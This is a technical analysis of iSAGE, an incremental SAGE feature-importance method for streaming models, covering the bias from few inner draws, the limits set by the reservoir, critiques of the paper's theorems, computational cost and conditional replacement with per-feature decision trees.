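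The running mean in iSAGE also retains old information, and it can adapt more slowly than the reservoir. Suppose again that the mean of x1 jumps from 0 to 3, which raises the mean prediction by 3. After 500 steps, a reservoir of 100 slots has replaced more than 99% of its outdated observations. With α = 0.001, the running mean is still 1.82 too low, which adds 1.82² = 3.3 to the loss with no features. Whichever feature comes first in the order gets the credit for removing this excess. Each of the two features comes first half the time, so each receives 1.65 too much credit on average. A feature that the model ignores would also receive a share of the excess credit. iPFI has no running mean, so it does not have this problem.

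### Why few inner draws bias the scores

With x1 hidden, the two model outputs in the example were 2.5 and 0.5, and the target was 3. iPFI would average the two losses, 0.25 and 6.25, to get 3.25, whereas iSAGE averages the predictions first and gets a loss of 2.25. SAGE also computes the loss from an averaged prediction, but the average should cover all possible replacements, not just two.

*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) analyses this type of calculation, in which one sampled average is nested inside another. If the outer function is linear in the inner average, as in iPFI, the two averages merge into one and a single inner draw is enough. Otherwise, the estimate generally stays biased for any fixed number of inner draws, however many outer samples the program takes.

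For squared loss, the size of the bias follows from the rule that a mean of m independent draws has 1/m of the variance of one draw. Muschalik and colleagues do not work it out, so the formulas and numbers from here to the discussion of their theorems are new calculations. Write V_S for the average variance of the model's output when the features in S stay fixed and the others vary. The expected loss for coalition S is then

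true loss + V_S / m

In the example, the true loss is 4 when only x1 is known and 1 when only x2 is known. The output's variance is also 4 and 1 in these two cases, so the expected losses are 4 + 4/m and 1 + 1/m. The loss with no features is still 5, apart from the tiny error in the running mean, and the loss with all features is 0.

| Order | Expected credit to x1 | Expected credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
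| x1 first | 5 − (4 + 4/m) = 1 − 4/m | 4 + 4/m |
| x2 first | 1 + 1/m | 5 − (1 + 1/m) = 4 − 1/m |
| Average | 1 − 1.5/m | 4 + 1.5/m |

The true SAGE values are 1 and 4. With one inner draw, the default in ixai, the expected scores are −0.5 and 5.5, so the first feature appears to do harm even though it accounts for a fifth of the model's improvement. With ten draws, the expected scores are 0.85 and 4.15.

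Smoothing over time does not remove this bias, because every step has the same expected error. The usual error estimates do not reveal it either. With normally distributed features, one draw per coalition and α = 0.001, the score for x1 has a standard deviation of about 0.18, ignoring the extra noise from shared observations. The bias is 1.5, about eight times as large. The confidence bound in ixai has terms for the noise and for starting the estimate at zero, but none for the number of inner draws. At the 95% level, the interval around the expected score would run from about −1.3 to 0.3, which excludes the true value of 1.

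### Which features gain and which lose

The same reasoning gives the expected score for any model with squared loss and independent draws:

φ(i) + ( ψ(i) − V/d ) / m

Here V is the variance of the model's output over all observations, and ψ(i) is feature i's Shapley share of that variance, so V/d is the average share. The bias moves credit from features with below-average shares to those with above-average shares, without changing the total. The penalty V/d arises because the first feature in each order replaces a precise running mean with a noisy average of m outputs.

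The *agrawal* rule based on salary and age shows the effect. Suppose a perfect model outputs 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refused one, ignoring the other seven features. The rule approves the same share of applicants in each age group, so age alone does not reduce the loss and gets credit only once salary is known.

| Feature | True SAGE value | Expected score, one draw | Expected score, ten draws |
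|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.151 | 0.276 | 0.164 |
| Age | 0.085 | 0.145 | 0.091 |
| Each ignored feature | 0 | −0.026 | −0.003 |

Marginal removal should give features that the model ignores an importance of exactly zero, but iSAGE loses this property when it uses only one draw. It still keeps the order of the features here, as it does for any perfect model with independent features, because each feature's share of the output variance then equals its SAGE value.

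For an imperfect model, the bias can hide the fact that a feature makes predictions worse. Suppose the target is x1, while the model predicts x1 + x2 and ignores x3, where all three features are independent and have variance 1. The true SAGE values are 1, −1 and 0, which show that x2 makes the predictions worse. With one draw, the expected scores are 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, so x2 scores the same as the ignored x3. This happens because a single random value of x2 adds as much error on average as the real value, so revealing x2 doesn't change the expected error. With ten draws, the expected scores are 1.03, −0.97 and −0.07, which clearly separate x2 from x3.

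### Other loss functions

The bias can also arise with absolute error and with cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers that output probabilities. Like squared loss, both are convex, so noise in the prediction can only raise the expected loss or leave it unchanged.

Using a single draw distorts the scores less under absolute error. With normally distributed features, the SAGE values in the two-feature example are 0.49 and 1.29 under this loss, and one draw gives expected scores of 0.33 and 1.46. The distortion can be much larger under cross-entropy. Suppose a classifier always gives one class 99% probability, and the hidden feature determines which class, with equal odds. The averaged prediction is 50%, for a loss of 0.69. With a single draw, the classifier gives the correct class either 99% or 1%, and the expected loss is 2.31. With ten draws, the expected loss falls to 0.75.

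Muschalik and colleagues used cross-entropy with one inner draw in their test against precomputed reference values, which they had calculated with ten inner draws. In other experiments they used five draws, or ten for a neural network that monitored 29 water-pressure sensors.

### The limit that the reservoir sets

More draws reduce the bias, but only up to a point, because they all come from the same L stored observations. Two draws at the same step pick the same slot with probability 1/L. Averaging m draws involves m² pairs, of which m pair a draw with itself and m(m − 1) pair two different draws. If the stored observations are independent, the variance of the averaged prediction is therefore

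V_S · [ 1/m + (1 − 1/m)/L ]

The factor in square brackets replaces 1/m in the formulas above. As m grows, it approaches 1/L rather than zero. The table applies it to the two-feature example with 100 slots.

| Inner draws (m) | 1/m | Factor with 100 slots | Expected score for x1 | Expected score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.208 | 0.69 | 4.31 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.84 | 4.16 |
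| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.97 | 4.03 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.01 | 0.985 | 4.015 |

To bring the error for x1 below 1%, a user would need both more than 150 slots and many draws. The steady turnover of a geometric reservoir keeps the noise of iPFI low, but it does not remove the need for that many slots here, because the loss squares each step's error before smoothing can cancel the errors across steps.

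In practice, the number of draws affects this bias more than the size of the reservoir does. With one draw, the reservoir's size has no effect. With ten draws, going from 100 slots to 1,000 lowers the factor only from 0.109 to 0.101, and the larger reservoir would take ten times as long to recover from feature drift. Choosing m different slots at each step works better and requires no extra computation. It makes the factor exactly 1/m for any m up to L, so using each of the 100 slots once gives 0.01, which drawing with replacement reaches only with unlimited draws.

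Batch SAGE has the same limit, which depends on the size of its background set. With the 512 background observations that Covert and colleagues used for three of their datasets, the factor cannot fall below about 0.002.

### Correcting the bias

Raising m takes more compute, since each extra draw means another run of the model for every coalition. How far to raise it depends on α. For smooth losses, Rainforth and colleagues show that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N + 1/m², where N is the number of outer samples, and that it is most efficient to increase N in proportion to m². Averaging over four times as many steps therefore means the number of inner draws should roughly double. Otherwise the bias soon outweighs the noise that the longer average removes.

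Squared loss allows a cheaper solution, because a program can estimate the excess from the same draws and subtract it. If s² is the sample variance of the m outputs, with m − 1 in the denominator, the corrected loss is

(averaged prediction − y)² − s²/m

With two draws, this equals the error of the first output times the error of the second. In the step shown earlier, the errors were −0.5 and −2.5, so the corrected loss for the coalition with x2 is 1.25 instead of 2.25. The estimate from a single step can be too low or too high, but its expected value is right. Rainforth and colleagues describe the general principle that a product of averages becomes a single average if each factor has its own independent draws.

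In the two-feature example, two corrected draws give expected scores of exactly 1 and 4, which no number of uncorrected draws achieves. The two draws must come from different slots, or the 1/L limit applies again. The correction adds little noise. With normally distributed features, the estimated loss for the coalition with x1 has a standard deviation of 8.9 with two corrected draws, 8.5 with two uncorrected draws and 11.3 with a single draw. The credits still add up to the total improvement because the corrections cancel along with the intermediate losses.

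The same problem arises in sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a numerical model's output. Researchers in that field use Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs. Covert and colleagues point out that these are the SAGE values for squared loss when the target is the model's own output. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) warns that estimates of the variance that a set of inputs explains can be "badly biased" with few inner samples. It recommends estimating the variance that the set leaves unexplained, which gives the same Shapley effects without bias. *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (2018) does this with a sample variance over only three inner draws. This method can't be used directly in iSAGE, because real targets differ from the model's output, but subtracting s²/m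 serves the same purpose.

iSAGE draws new replacement observations each time it reveals a feature. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) notes that independent new samples at successive steps can increase the variance of each feature's contribution, and links the samples along the random order instead. For marginal removal, a program could keep the same m replacement observations for the whole order. Suppose the two-feature example has a third feature that the model ignores, and the order reveals it right after x1. With one fresh draw per coalition, the third feature's credit has an expected value of zero but a standard deviation of 13.9, although the total improvement is only 5. If the program uses the same replacement observation before and after revealing the third feature, the model's output does not change, so the credit is exactly zero.

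Cross-entropy has no equally simple correction, because the logarithm of an average is not a product of averages. The straightforward remedy is to use a larger m.

### The three theorems

Muschalik and colleagues prove three results about iSAGE, assuming that the model is fixed, the data always come from the same distribution, and the replacement values are independent draws from the true distribution. They explain that a theory for changing streams would need strong assumptions about the data and the learned model.

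**Convergence.** The first theorem is that the score converges to the SAGE value as m and the number of steps t both go to infinity, but the proof covers only the expected score. With a fixed α, the score itself keeps fluctuating, and by the second theorem its variance does not go to zero. The proof of the first theorem also treats the loss of the running mean as the loss of the exact mean prediction, which for a fixed α leaves the tiny error described above.

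The second theorem bounds the variance of the score by σ² · α/(2 − α), which is O(α), where σ² is the variance of one credit. The bound holds for any number of draws m, but with few draws the score varies around the wrong value. The proof assumes that credits at different steps are independent. In a real run, they share the running mean and the reservoir, and each new observation can later become a replacement. With a geometric reservoir, this dependence should raise the constant but leave the variance at O(α), as it does for iPFI.

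The third theorem bounds the gap between iSAGE and the batch SAGE estimate from the same t observations. It sets α = 1/t and again requires unlimited m. Under these conditions, the probability that the gap exceeds ε is O(1/t) for every ε above (1 − α)^(t−t0+1).

The theorem is weaker than it looks. With α = 1/t, the lower limit for ε approaches 1/e, so the theorem never covers gaps smaller than about 0.37. This is because the score starts at zero, which leaves its expected value 37% too low however long the stream runs. The limit should also depend on the size of the SAGE value. In the example, x2 has a SAGE value of 4, but its expected score approaches 2.53. That leaves a gap of 1.47, yet the theorem implies that gaps above 0.5 become ever rarer. As written, the theorem is valid only for SAGE values between −1 and 1.

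The definition of iSAGE in the same paper starts from the first credit instead of zero, but the result still does not hold, because this one noisy credit would keep 37% of the weight. Dividing the score by the sum of the weights so far, as iPDP does, removes the problem. The gap to batch SAGE then shrinks to zero, and the variance is about 8% higher than that of a plain average over the same steps. In a static setting, the equal weights in ixai achieve the same without the extra variance.

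The table compares the assumptions with what happens on a real stream.

| Assumption | Theorems that need it | On a real stream |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | All three | Fails while the model learns |
| Stationary data | All three | Fails after any drift; the reservoir and the running mean both hold outdated information |
| Draws from the true distribution | All three | Holds for a single draw if observations are independent and nothing drifts |
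| Independent draws | All three | Fails, because all draws come from the same L observations |
| Unlimited inner draws | Convergence and closeness to batch SAGE | Fails; the default is one |

A model that keeps learning and data that drift would cause trouble for any incremental method. The reservoir also breaks the independence of the draws, which undermines the first and third theorems even on a stable stream. Even with unlimited draws, a reservoir gives the model's average output over the L stored observations rather than over the population, so the expected loss of each partly known coalition stays too high by V_S/L. Batch SAGE has similar conditions. Covert and colleagues prove that it converges if the dataset is arbitrarily large and both the number of rounds and m go to infinity, while its variance falls with the number of rounds for any m.

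## How many model evaluations are saved, and at what accuracy

Model predictions account for nearly all the running time that iPFI adds, so the number of model evaluations is a good measure of how much computation an importance method needs. For iSAGE, this number depends on the number of features, d, and the number of inner draws, m.

### Counting the evaluations

For every observation, iSAGE reveals the d features one at a time, which produces d coalitions, and runs the model m times for each, once per draw. This takes d·m evaluations, plus one on the unaltered observation for the running mean of the predictions. The last coalition contains every feature, so a program can reuse the unaltered prediction for it and reduce the total to (d − 1)·m + 1. With ten features and five draws, this is 46 evaluations instead of 51. With one draw, iSAGE needs d evaluations, one fewer than iPFI, but using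 only one draw biases its scores.

The simplest alternative is to store the latest w observations with their targets and recompute SAGE on them with the current model. Muschalik and colleagues call this sliding-window SAGE and use it as their baseline. One recomputation takes about w·d·m model evaluations. The table compares the number of evaluations for d = 10, m = 5 and w = 1,000, leaving out the few extra ones needed for the mean prediction.

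| Method | Evaluations per observation | Cost relative to iSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| iSAGE | 50 | 1 |
| Window, recomputed at every step | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Window, recomputed every 50 steps | 1,000 | 20 |
| Window, recomputed every 1,000 steps | 50 | 1 |

If the model takes one millisecond per prediction, iSAGE spends 0.05 seconds on each observation, while a single recomputation takes 50 seconds.

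The factor of 20 in the third row is the same for any d, m and w. Each observation stays in the window for w steps, so a program that recomputes every w/20 steps explains it 20 times, whereas iSAGE explains it once, when it arrives.

iSAGE avoids the repetition by reusing past estimates. The smoothed score retains the earlier credits, so each step only has to add one new credit per feature. The window method discards its previous result and starts again.

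The window method uses twenty times as many model evaluations, and the only benefit is that its scores always come from a recent version of the model. Its scores are no more precise, because a smoothed score with α = 2/(w + 1) is as precise as a plain average over w independent credits when the model and data are not changing.

The reservoir saves memory rather than model evaluations. With ten features, a window of 1,000 observations holds 11,000 values, including the targets. iSAGE with 100 slots holds 1,000 feature values, ten scores and a running mean. Averaging over a longer period requires a longer window in the windowed method, but only a smaller α in iSAGE, with no change in reservoir size.

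### A test with known SAGE values

To measure accuracy under drift, Muschalik and colleagues built streams for which they knew the SAGE values in advance. They trained an adaptive random forest of three trees on each of the first six *agrawal* loan rules, using 20,000 observations per forest. They then computed each forest's reference values with batch SAGE, using 25,000 further observations and ten inner draws.

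The forests stayed fixed during the test. At each step, with probability 0.0005, 0.0002 or 0.0001, the stream switched to another loan rule and the forest already trained on that rule. Switches therefore came every 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 observations on average. Both methods used cross-entropy loss and one inner draw, and α was set to 2/(w + 1) to match the window length w.

The table gives the mean squared error over 20 repetitions. The window method recomputed every w/20 steps, so it took 20 times as much computation as iSAGE.

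| w | iSAGE, frequent switches | Window, frequent | iSAGE, medium | Window, medium | iSAGE, rare | Window, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.094 | 0.151 | 0.103 | 0.139 | 0.057 | 0.066 |
| 500 | 0.034 | 0.248 | 0.027 | 0.191 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.420 | 0.027 | 0.320 | 0.013 | 0.078 |
| 2,000 | 0.051 | 0.690 | 0.034 | 0.582 | 0.015 | 0.139 |

iSAGE has the lower error in all twelve comparisons. At w = 1,000, the error of the window method is 11 times as large with frequent switches, 12 times with medium ones and 6 times with rare ones. The two methods are closest with short windows and rare switches, where noise dominates and both should have about the same amount of it.

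Comparing the methods at the same w exaggerates iSAGE's advantage over the window method, because they work best at different settings. With frequent switches, for example, a user of the window method would choose a window of 100, not 1,000. When each method uses its best setting from the table, the window method's error is four to five times that of iSAGE: 0.151 against 0.034 with frequent switches, 0.139 against 0.027 with medium ones and 0.049 against 0.013 with rare ones.

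The gap is smaller still in mean absolute error, which gives less weight to brief large errors. At the best settings, the window method's error is 0.452 against 0.275 with frequent switches, 0.335 against 0.225 with medium ones, and 0.219 against 0.153 with rare ones. These figures are probably sums over the nine features, since a mean absolute error of 0.275 per feature is incompatible with a mean squared error of 0.038. So the window method is only moderately worse most of the time, but it occasionally makes large errors.

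### Why the window method fails after a switch

A lack of evaluations does not explain the window method's errors. Muschalik and colleagues cut its evaluations to the number iSAGE uses by recomputing only once every w steps. At w = 1,000, its error rose only from 0.420 to 0.462 with frequent switches, from 0.320 to 0.399 with medium ones, and from 0.078 to 0.080 with rare ones.

The cause is a mismatch between the model and the stored targets. Just after a switch, the program evaluates the new forest on a window of observations whose targets nearly all come from the old loan rule. Suppose a classifier gives the class it predicts 99% probability, and the old and new rules disagree on half of all applicants. With no features known, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The new model's loss is 0.01 where the rules agree and 4.61 where they disagree, or 2.31 on average. The features together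 appear to raise the loss by 1.61, when they actually lower it by 0.68. The scores recover only as new observations fill the window.

iSAGE computes each credit when the observation arrives, with the model in use at that time. Every credit in its average is therefore correct for either the old rule or the new one, and the expected score moves gradually from the old value to the new. In the example, the sum of the scores would stay at 0.68 throughout.

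The window has one advantage after a switch, because w steps later it has dropped every old observation, while the smoothed score still gives 13.5% of its weight to credits from before the switch. Muschalik and colleagues note that the window method sometimes reaches the new values sooner.

### What the test favours

The result depends on how often switches occur. A window of 1,000 observations contains a switch 39% of the time in the frequent setting, 18% in the medium one and 10% in the rare one. On a stream that stays stable for 100,000 observations, that share would be about 1%, and the two methods would be almost equally accurate. iSAGE would then be preferable mainly because it needs less computation.

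The test also favours iSAGE because the model and the loan rule change at the same step. A model that learns from the stream keeps applying the old rule for a while. Until it adapts, the old observations in the window match the model, and iSAGE's new credits come from wrong predictions. In the example above, each new set of credits would sum to −1.61 on average until the model adapted. These credits correctly reflect the model's poor performance, but they stay in the smoothed score after the model recovers. The size of iSAGE's advantage on a learning model is therefore uncertain.

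The test provides little evidence about geometric sampling itself. The *agrawal* rules for deciding on a loan differ, but the applicants come from the same distribution. Each switch between rules is therefore a function drift, after which uniform sampling should do about as well as geometric sampling. The results do support smoothing rather than recomputation.

Both methods used one inner draw, so both have the bias described earlier, and the comparison between the two methods is fair in this respect. The reference values have much less of this bias, so the measured error includes its square. Because that error fell to 0.013, the bias must have been fairly small for these forests.

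The window baseline with 20 recomputations per window used about 180 model evaluations per observation on the nine features. A user who can run that many would do better to use iSAGE with 20 inner draws per coalition, which needs the same number. For squared loss and a reservoir of 100, this would remove about 94% of the bias from using a single draw.

### Comparison with batch SAGE on a fixed model

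Muschalik and colleagues also checked iSAGE against ordinary SAGE on static datasets and models. They used the *bank*, *adult*, *bike* and *california* (house prices) datasets. The models were boosted trees, a random forest and two incrementally trained tree models. They fed each dataset to iSAGE as a shuffled stream, with α = 0.001 or 0.0005, and repeated the runs 10 to 20 times.

iSAGE's average scores were similar to batch SAGE's but varied more from run to run. Muschalik and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing, which gives more weight to recent observations, and to the lack of access to later data. On *california*, batch SAGE weights all 20,640 observations equally, while iSAGE with α = 0.001 is as precise as an average over 1,999, so its standard deviation should be about 3.2 times as large, or 2.3 times with α = 0.0005.

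The observed difference between runs probably overstates this. Batch runs on one dataset use the same observations and differ only in their random draws. iSAGE runs also differ in which observations most affect the final score, because that score depends mostly on the last few thousand observations in the shuffled order.

iSAGE saves model evaluations only when the importance scores need to stay current while the model changes. On a finished dataset, one pass over N observations takes about N·d·m evaluations with either iSAGE or batch SAGE, and batch SAGE gives the more precise result.

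Applying the batch formula to a changing model one observation at a time also takes little compute, the same amount as iSAGE. But Muschalik and colleagues show that it produces wrong scores, because it gives every past credit equal weight.

### Electricity prices and water sensors

Muschalik and colleagues used iSAGE and iPFI to explain an adaptive random forest as it learned on *elec2*. The two methods ranked the features similarly, although their scores were on different scales. Both showed the change after the recorded Victoria price began to vary. A plot of the model's performance alone would have hidden it.

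On a single incremental decision tree, iSAGE, iPFI and mean decrease in impurity (MDI) all identified the same two features as the most important. MDI scores a feature by how much the splits on it separate the classes, so it needs no additional predictions but works only for trees.

No reference values exist for *elec2*, so agreement between methods is the main evidence, although the methods can share errors. However, the Victoria price is known to have a true score of exactly zero during the period when it stays at zero, because replacing it changes nothing.

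With five inner draws, iSAGE needs about 40 model evaluations per observation on this stream, or 1.8 million in total. Recomputing SAGE on a window of 1,000 observations would take 1.8 billion evaluations if done at every step, or 36 million if done every 50 steps.

Another experiment used simulated pressure readings from 29 sensors in L-Town, a virtual water network. Muschalik and colleagues introduced a sensor fault at step 2,160 and another at step 6,840. The model was an autoencoder, a neural network that compressed the 29 readings to 3 numbers and then tried to reconstruct them. It learned from each new observation. A large reconstruction error suggests that something unusual has happened, and iSAGE divided the model's reconstruction performance among the sensors.

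This experiment used ten inner draws and α = 0.001, so it took about 290 evaluations per observation. A window of equivalent length would need 580,000 for each recomputation. However, the smoothing makes the scores slow to respond, since 693 steps after a fault, half of their weight still comes from before it. The reconstruction error is a better alarm, and the scores are more useful for identifying which sensor caused the fault. By the second fault, credits from before the first one carry less than 1% of the weight, so the two faults hardly overlap in the scores.

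### Faster estimates on a fixed dataset

More recent papers reduce the computation needed for Shapley-based explanations in other ways. Their experiments use baselines other than iSAGE, so the savings they report can't be taken as savings over iSAGE.

Several of these methods build on KernelSHAP, which draws coalitions at random, computes their values and fits a weighted linear model that predicts a coalition's value from the features in it. The model's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this procedure iterative. It draws a small batch of coalitions, combines the result with the previous estimate using a fixed weight, and repeats until the estimate appears stable. A penalty on large updates reduces the effect of unlucky batches. The combination rule has the same form as smoothing in iSAGE, but it averages over repeated batches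 from one dataset rather than over time.

The largest saving was on New York Airbnb listings with a neural network, where the more stable variant took 4.87 seconds, 85% less than SAGE's 32.80 seconds. On the other three datasets, this variant saved 65% to 78% of the time. The scores correlated with SAGE's at 0.95 to 0.997.

These savings are measured in seconds under a common stopping threshold, not in model evaluations for a given accuracy. The stopping rule divides the variance of the successive estimates by their number, which would be appropriate if the method returned the average of independent estimates, but it returns only the last one. Part of the time saved may therefore come from stopping earlier, with a less precise estimate than the rule indicates.

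The procedure could fairly easily use a geometric reservoir in place of the fixed background set that Fan and colleagues use to fill in removed features. They also need labelled observations to measure the loss. If these came from a store of old observations, function drift would cause the same mismatch as in the window method. It would be safer to draw a batch of coalitions for each new observation and carry the estimate forward.

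### Avoiding repeated coalitions

KernelSHAP usually draws coalitions with replacement, so it often repeats them. With ten features, 500 draws from its usual distribution contain only about 255 different coalitions on average. In *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, Aanes (2026) groups the coalitions by size, calculates how many to take from each group and draws them without repetition. The procedure also includes the complement of every coalition it selects.

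The new procedure performed about as well as an improved version of KernelSHAP that draws with replacement, so it does not substantially reduce the number of model evaluations needed. Its main benefit is a better estimate of the uncertainty. Formulas for sampling without replacement account for the fact that no sampling error remains once the sample contains every coalition.

iSAGE would gain little from avoiding repeats. Within one step, the coalitions along a random order are all different. If a coalition returns at a later step, it comes with a new observation, new replacement values and possibly a changed model, so the evaluation still adds information. Pairing seems more promising. A program could follow each random order with its reverse at the next step, so that a feature revealed early once is revealed late the next time. This would need no extra evaluations and would work with any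 reservoir.

### Choosing coalitions and learning from them

When computing a single coalition value takes a lot of computation, choosing the next coalition carefully can be worth the extra time. *ShapleIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to the coalition values computed so far. It then selects the coalition that is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values.

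The experiments set a budget of at most 512 coalition values per task, under 1% of the 65,536 coalitions in the tasks with 16 players. Across 15 tasks, the method was at least as accurate as established estimators at equal budgets, except over short budget ranges. In many of these tasks, each value required training a new model.

Selection is slow. Refitting the Gaussian process took up to about 2 minutes per step with up to 16 players, and up to 25 minutes with up to 100. In 2 minutes, a model that takes one millisecond per prediction could make 120,000 predictions, enough for iSAGE to process 2,400 observations with ten features and five draws. The method also assumes that the coalition values do not change during selection. It could occasionally audit a frozen copy of a slow model using a frozen copy of the reservoir, but it isn't suited to continuous updates.

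Training a proxy model on coalitions already evaluated can take less computation. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compute the values of a sample of coalitions and train boosted trees to predict them. They then calculate Shapley values, or the joint effects of several features, exactly from the trees. Where it helps, they correct for the proxy's remaining error, which they estimate from the same sample.

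On 54 datasets, their method was more accurate than the previous best estimators for the same number of evaluations, often by several orders of magnitude. In one example, they used 2,048 model calls to explain a model that matches images with text. These explanations are for single predictions, whereas SAGE explains the loss over a whole population. The gain is largest when there are many features. With 11 features there are only 2,048 coalitions, so 2,048 calls would cover all of them.

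A proxy could extend the reuse of past estimates in iSAGE. Each step produces a loss for d coalitions, and iSAGE uses only the differences between neighbouring losses. An incremental tree model could learn from all these losses and estimate the losses of coalitions that recent orders have not visited. The reservoir would still supply the replacement values. The proxy would reduce noise, but it would also learn the bias that comes from using few inner draws, and it would need a way to discard losses from an outdated model. Thies and colleagues test only fixed models, so these benefits have not yet been shown on a stream.

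### Recomputing only after a drift

Another way to save evaluations is to compute the more demanding explanations only when the data have changed. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method, DAFI, for adaptive random forests that monitor communication networks. DAFI compares the distribution of each feature in two successive batches of training data with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the test detects drift, DAFI computes SHAP scores; otherwise, it uses MDI, which takes much less computation.

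On the network data, DAFI took 674 seconds, 55% less than the 1,488 seconds it took to run SHAP every time. On electricity and weather data, DAFI saved around 35% of the time. DAFI's most important features and their order matched those from SHAP in 40% of cases on the network data, compared with 9% for MDI alone.

The match with SHAP is partly automatic, because DAFI agrees with SHAP whenever it runs SHAP. Its running time suggests that it ran SHAP on about 45% of the batches. Choosing 45% of the batches at random would have given a match of about 50%, higher than the 40% reported. The true share may have been lower than 45%, because SHAP takes longer on later batches, which have more features. But these figures do not show that the drift test picks better times to run SHAP than random choice would.

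The test also uses only the features, so it misses drift that changes the function but not the feature distribution. DAFI then continues to use MDI when the importance scores may be changing most. A detector that monitors prediction errors would catch many of these cases.

This is the easiest of the newer approaches to combine with a geometric reservoir. Belkhiter and colleagues mention iPFI but test only SHAP and MDI. With iSAGE, a program could explain every fifth observation in stable periods and every observation after an alarm. This would cut the evaluations in stable periods by 80%. To average over the same length of time, α would have to be five times as large in those periods, making the scores about 2.2 times as noisy.

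Updating the reservoir needs no model evaluations, so the program could keep storing every observation even when it skips the explanation. Recent replacement values would then be available as soon as the detector raised an alarm. After a feature drift, the reservoir would still hold some outdated values for a few hundred steps, so the first scores after an alarm would be the least reliable.

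## Replacement values that respect the links between features

The basic reservoir supplies replacement values without regard to the kept features, so it can create impossible inputs. Muschalik and colleagues adapted geometric sampling to conditional removal, which chooses replacement values that fit the kept features. Their version uses decision trees to sort past observations into groups and keeps a separate geometric reservoir for each group.

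### One decision tree per feature

For each feature, the method trains a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree to predict that feature from all the others. This is a decision tree for data streams that adds a split once enough observations support it and replaces branches whose predictions get worse. In the *agrawal* data, the tree for commission should split on salary at 75,000, because nobody who earns more receives a commission. Applicants in the same leaf then have similar commissions, so one applicant's value can replace another's.

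Each new observation updates every tree in three steps:

1. The tree learns from the observation, which may add or remove leaves.
2. The program creates a reservoir for each new leaf and deletes the reservoirs of leaves that no longer exist.
3. The program finds the leaf to which the observation belongs and stores the observation there, overwriting a random old one if the reservoir is full.

To replace a removed feature, the program walks down that feature's tree. At a split on a kept feature, it follows the observation's own value. At a split on another removed feature, it picks a branch at random, in proportion to how many past observations took each one. It then draws a value from the reservoir of the leaf it reaches. Because of the random choice of branch, d trees are enough for all 2^d coalitions. iPFI removes only one feature at a time, so it never encounters a split on another removed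 feature.

New leaves have few or no stored observations. The pseudo-code has no rule for a walk that ends at an empty reservoir, so an implementation needs a fallback, such as an ordinary geometric reservoir.

### One replacement, step by step

Suppose the commission tree splits on salary at 75,000, and its low-salary branch splits again on age at 40. The applicant is 35 years old, and iSAGE has reached a coalition that contains age but neither salary nor commission. The program replaces the commission as follows:

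1. The first split is on salary, which is unknown. In the past, 42% of applicants took the low-salary branch and 58% the high-salary branch. The random choice selects the low-salary branch.
2. The next split is on age, which is known, so the program follows the branch for applicants under 40.
3. The leaf's reservoir holds the commissions of young applicants with low salaries. The program picks a random slot, which contains 40,000.

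If the coalition had contained a salary of 120,000 for the applicant, the walk would have ended in the high-salary leaf, where every stored commission is zero.

The program then replaces the salary through a separate walk down the salary tree. That tree splits on commission, which is also unknown, so the program again chooses a branch at random. With a probability of 58%, it reaches the leaf for applicants without a commission and might draw a salary of 120,000. The model would then receive a high salary together with a commission, an impossible combination.

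When both salary and commission are unknown, 49% of the replacement pairs are impossible. The papers on the method do not discuss this problem, but it follows from the algorithm. The basic reservoir takes both values from the same past observation, so it produces impossible pairs only when exactly one of the two features is unknown.

With nine features, iSAGE evaluates eight partly known coalitions at each step. On average, exactly one of salary and commission is unknown in 3.3 of them, and both are unknown in 2.3. Impossible pairs of the two therefore occur in about 20% of these inputs with the basic reservoir, and perfectly accurate trees only reduce this to about 14%. A program could avoid most of the rest by replacing features one at a time and treating each replacement as known in the next walk. If it drew a salary of 120,000, for example, it would then draw a commission of zero.

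The random choice also ignores the information that the kept features contain about the removed one. Suppose two features are identical and the tree for a third feature splits on the first. If only the second is known, its value is enough to pick the right branch, but the program still chooses at random.

TreeSHAP, a Shapley method for tree-based models, handles unknown features the same way. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) tested it on ten dependent features with skewed distributions. Its mean absolute error was 1.181, compared with 1.182 for a method that assumes independence and 0.199 for the best conditional estimator. The trees in iSAGE may do better because they learn the links between features, whereas TreeSHAP uses the trees of the model being explained. However, no published test compares iSAGE's scores with exact conditional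 values.

### Memory and age

Muschalik and colleagues give the memory use as O(d · T^R · L). The method keeps one tree for each of the d features. If each split has at most T branches and a tree is at most R splits deep, the tree has at most T^R leaves. Each leaf has a reservoir with L slots.

For nine features, two branches per split, a depth of five and 100 slots per leaf, this comes to 9 · 32 · 100 = 28,800 slots. The pseudo-code stores a whole observation in each slot, or 259,200 values, although each leaf only needs values of its own tree's feature, such as commissions in the commission tree. Storing only those would take 28,800 values, compared with 900 for the basic reservoir. The number of model evaluations does not change, but the program has to train nine trees on each observation.

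The trees also make the replacement values older, which the papers do not mention. A leaf's reservoir changes only when an observation reaches that leaf. If 1% of observations do, a stored value stays for an average of 100 visits, or 10,000 steps of the stream, compared with 100 steps in the basic reservoir.

Rarely visited leaves hold older values, but programs draw from them less often, and the two effects cancel. If a leaf with L slots receives a share q of the observations, its values have a mean age of L/q steps, and about a share q of the draws come from it. Each leaf therefore adds L steps to the overall mean age, which equals L times the number of leaves. With 32 leaves of 100 slots, replacement values are 3,200 steps old on average. If the leaves receive equal shares of the observations, 73% of draws still return outdated values 1,000 steps after a feature drifts, compared with 0.004%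 for the basic reservoir.

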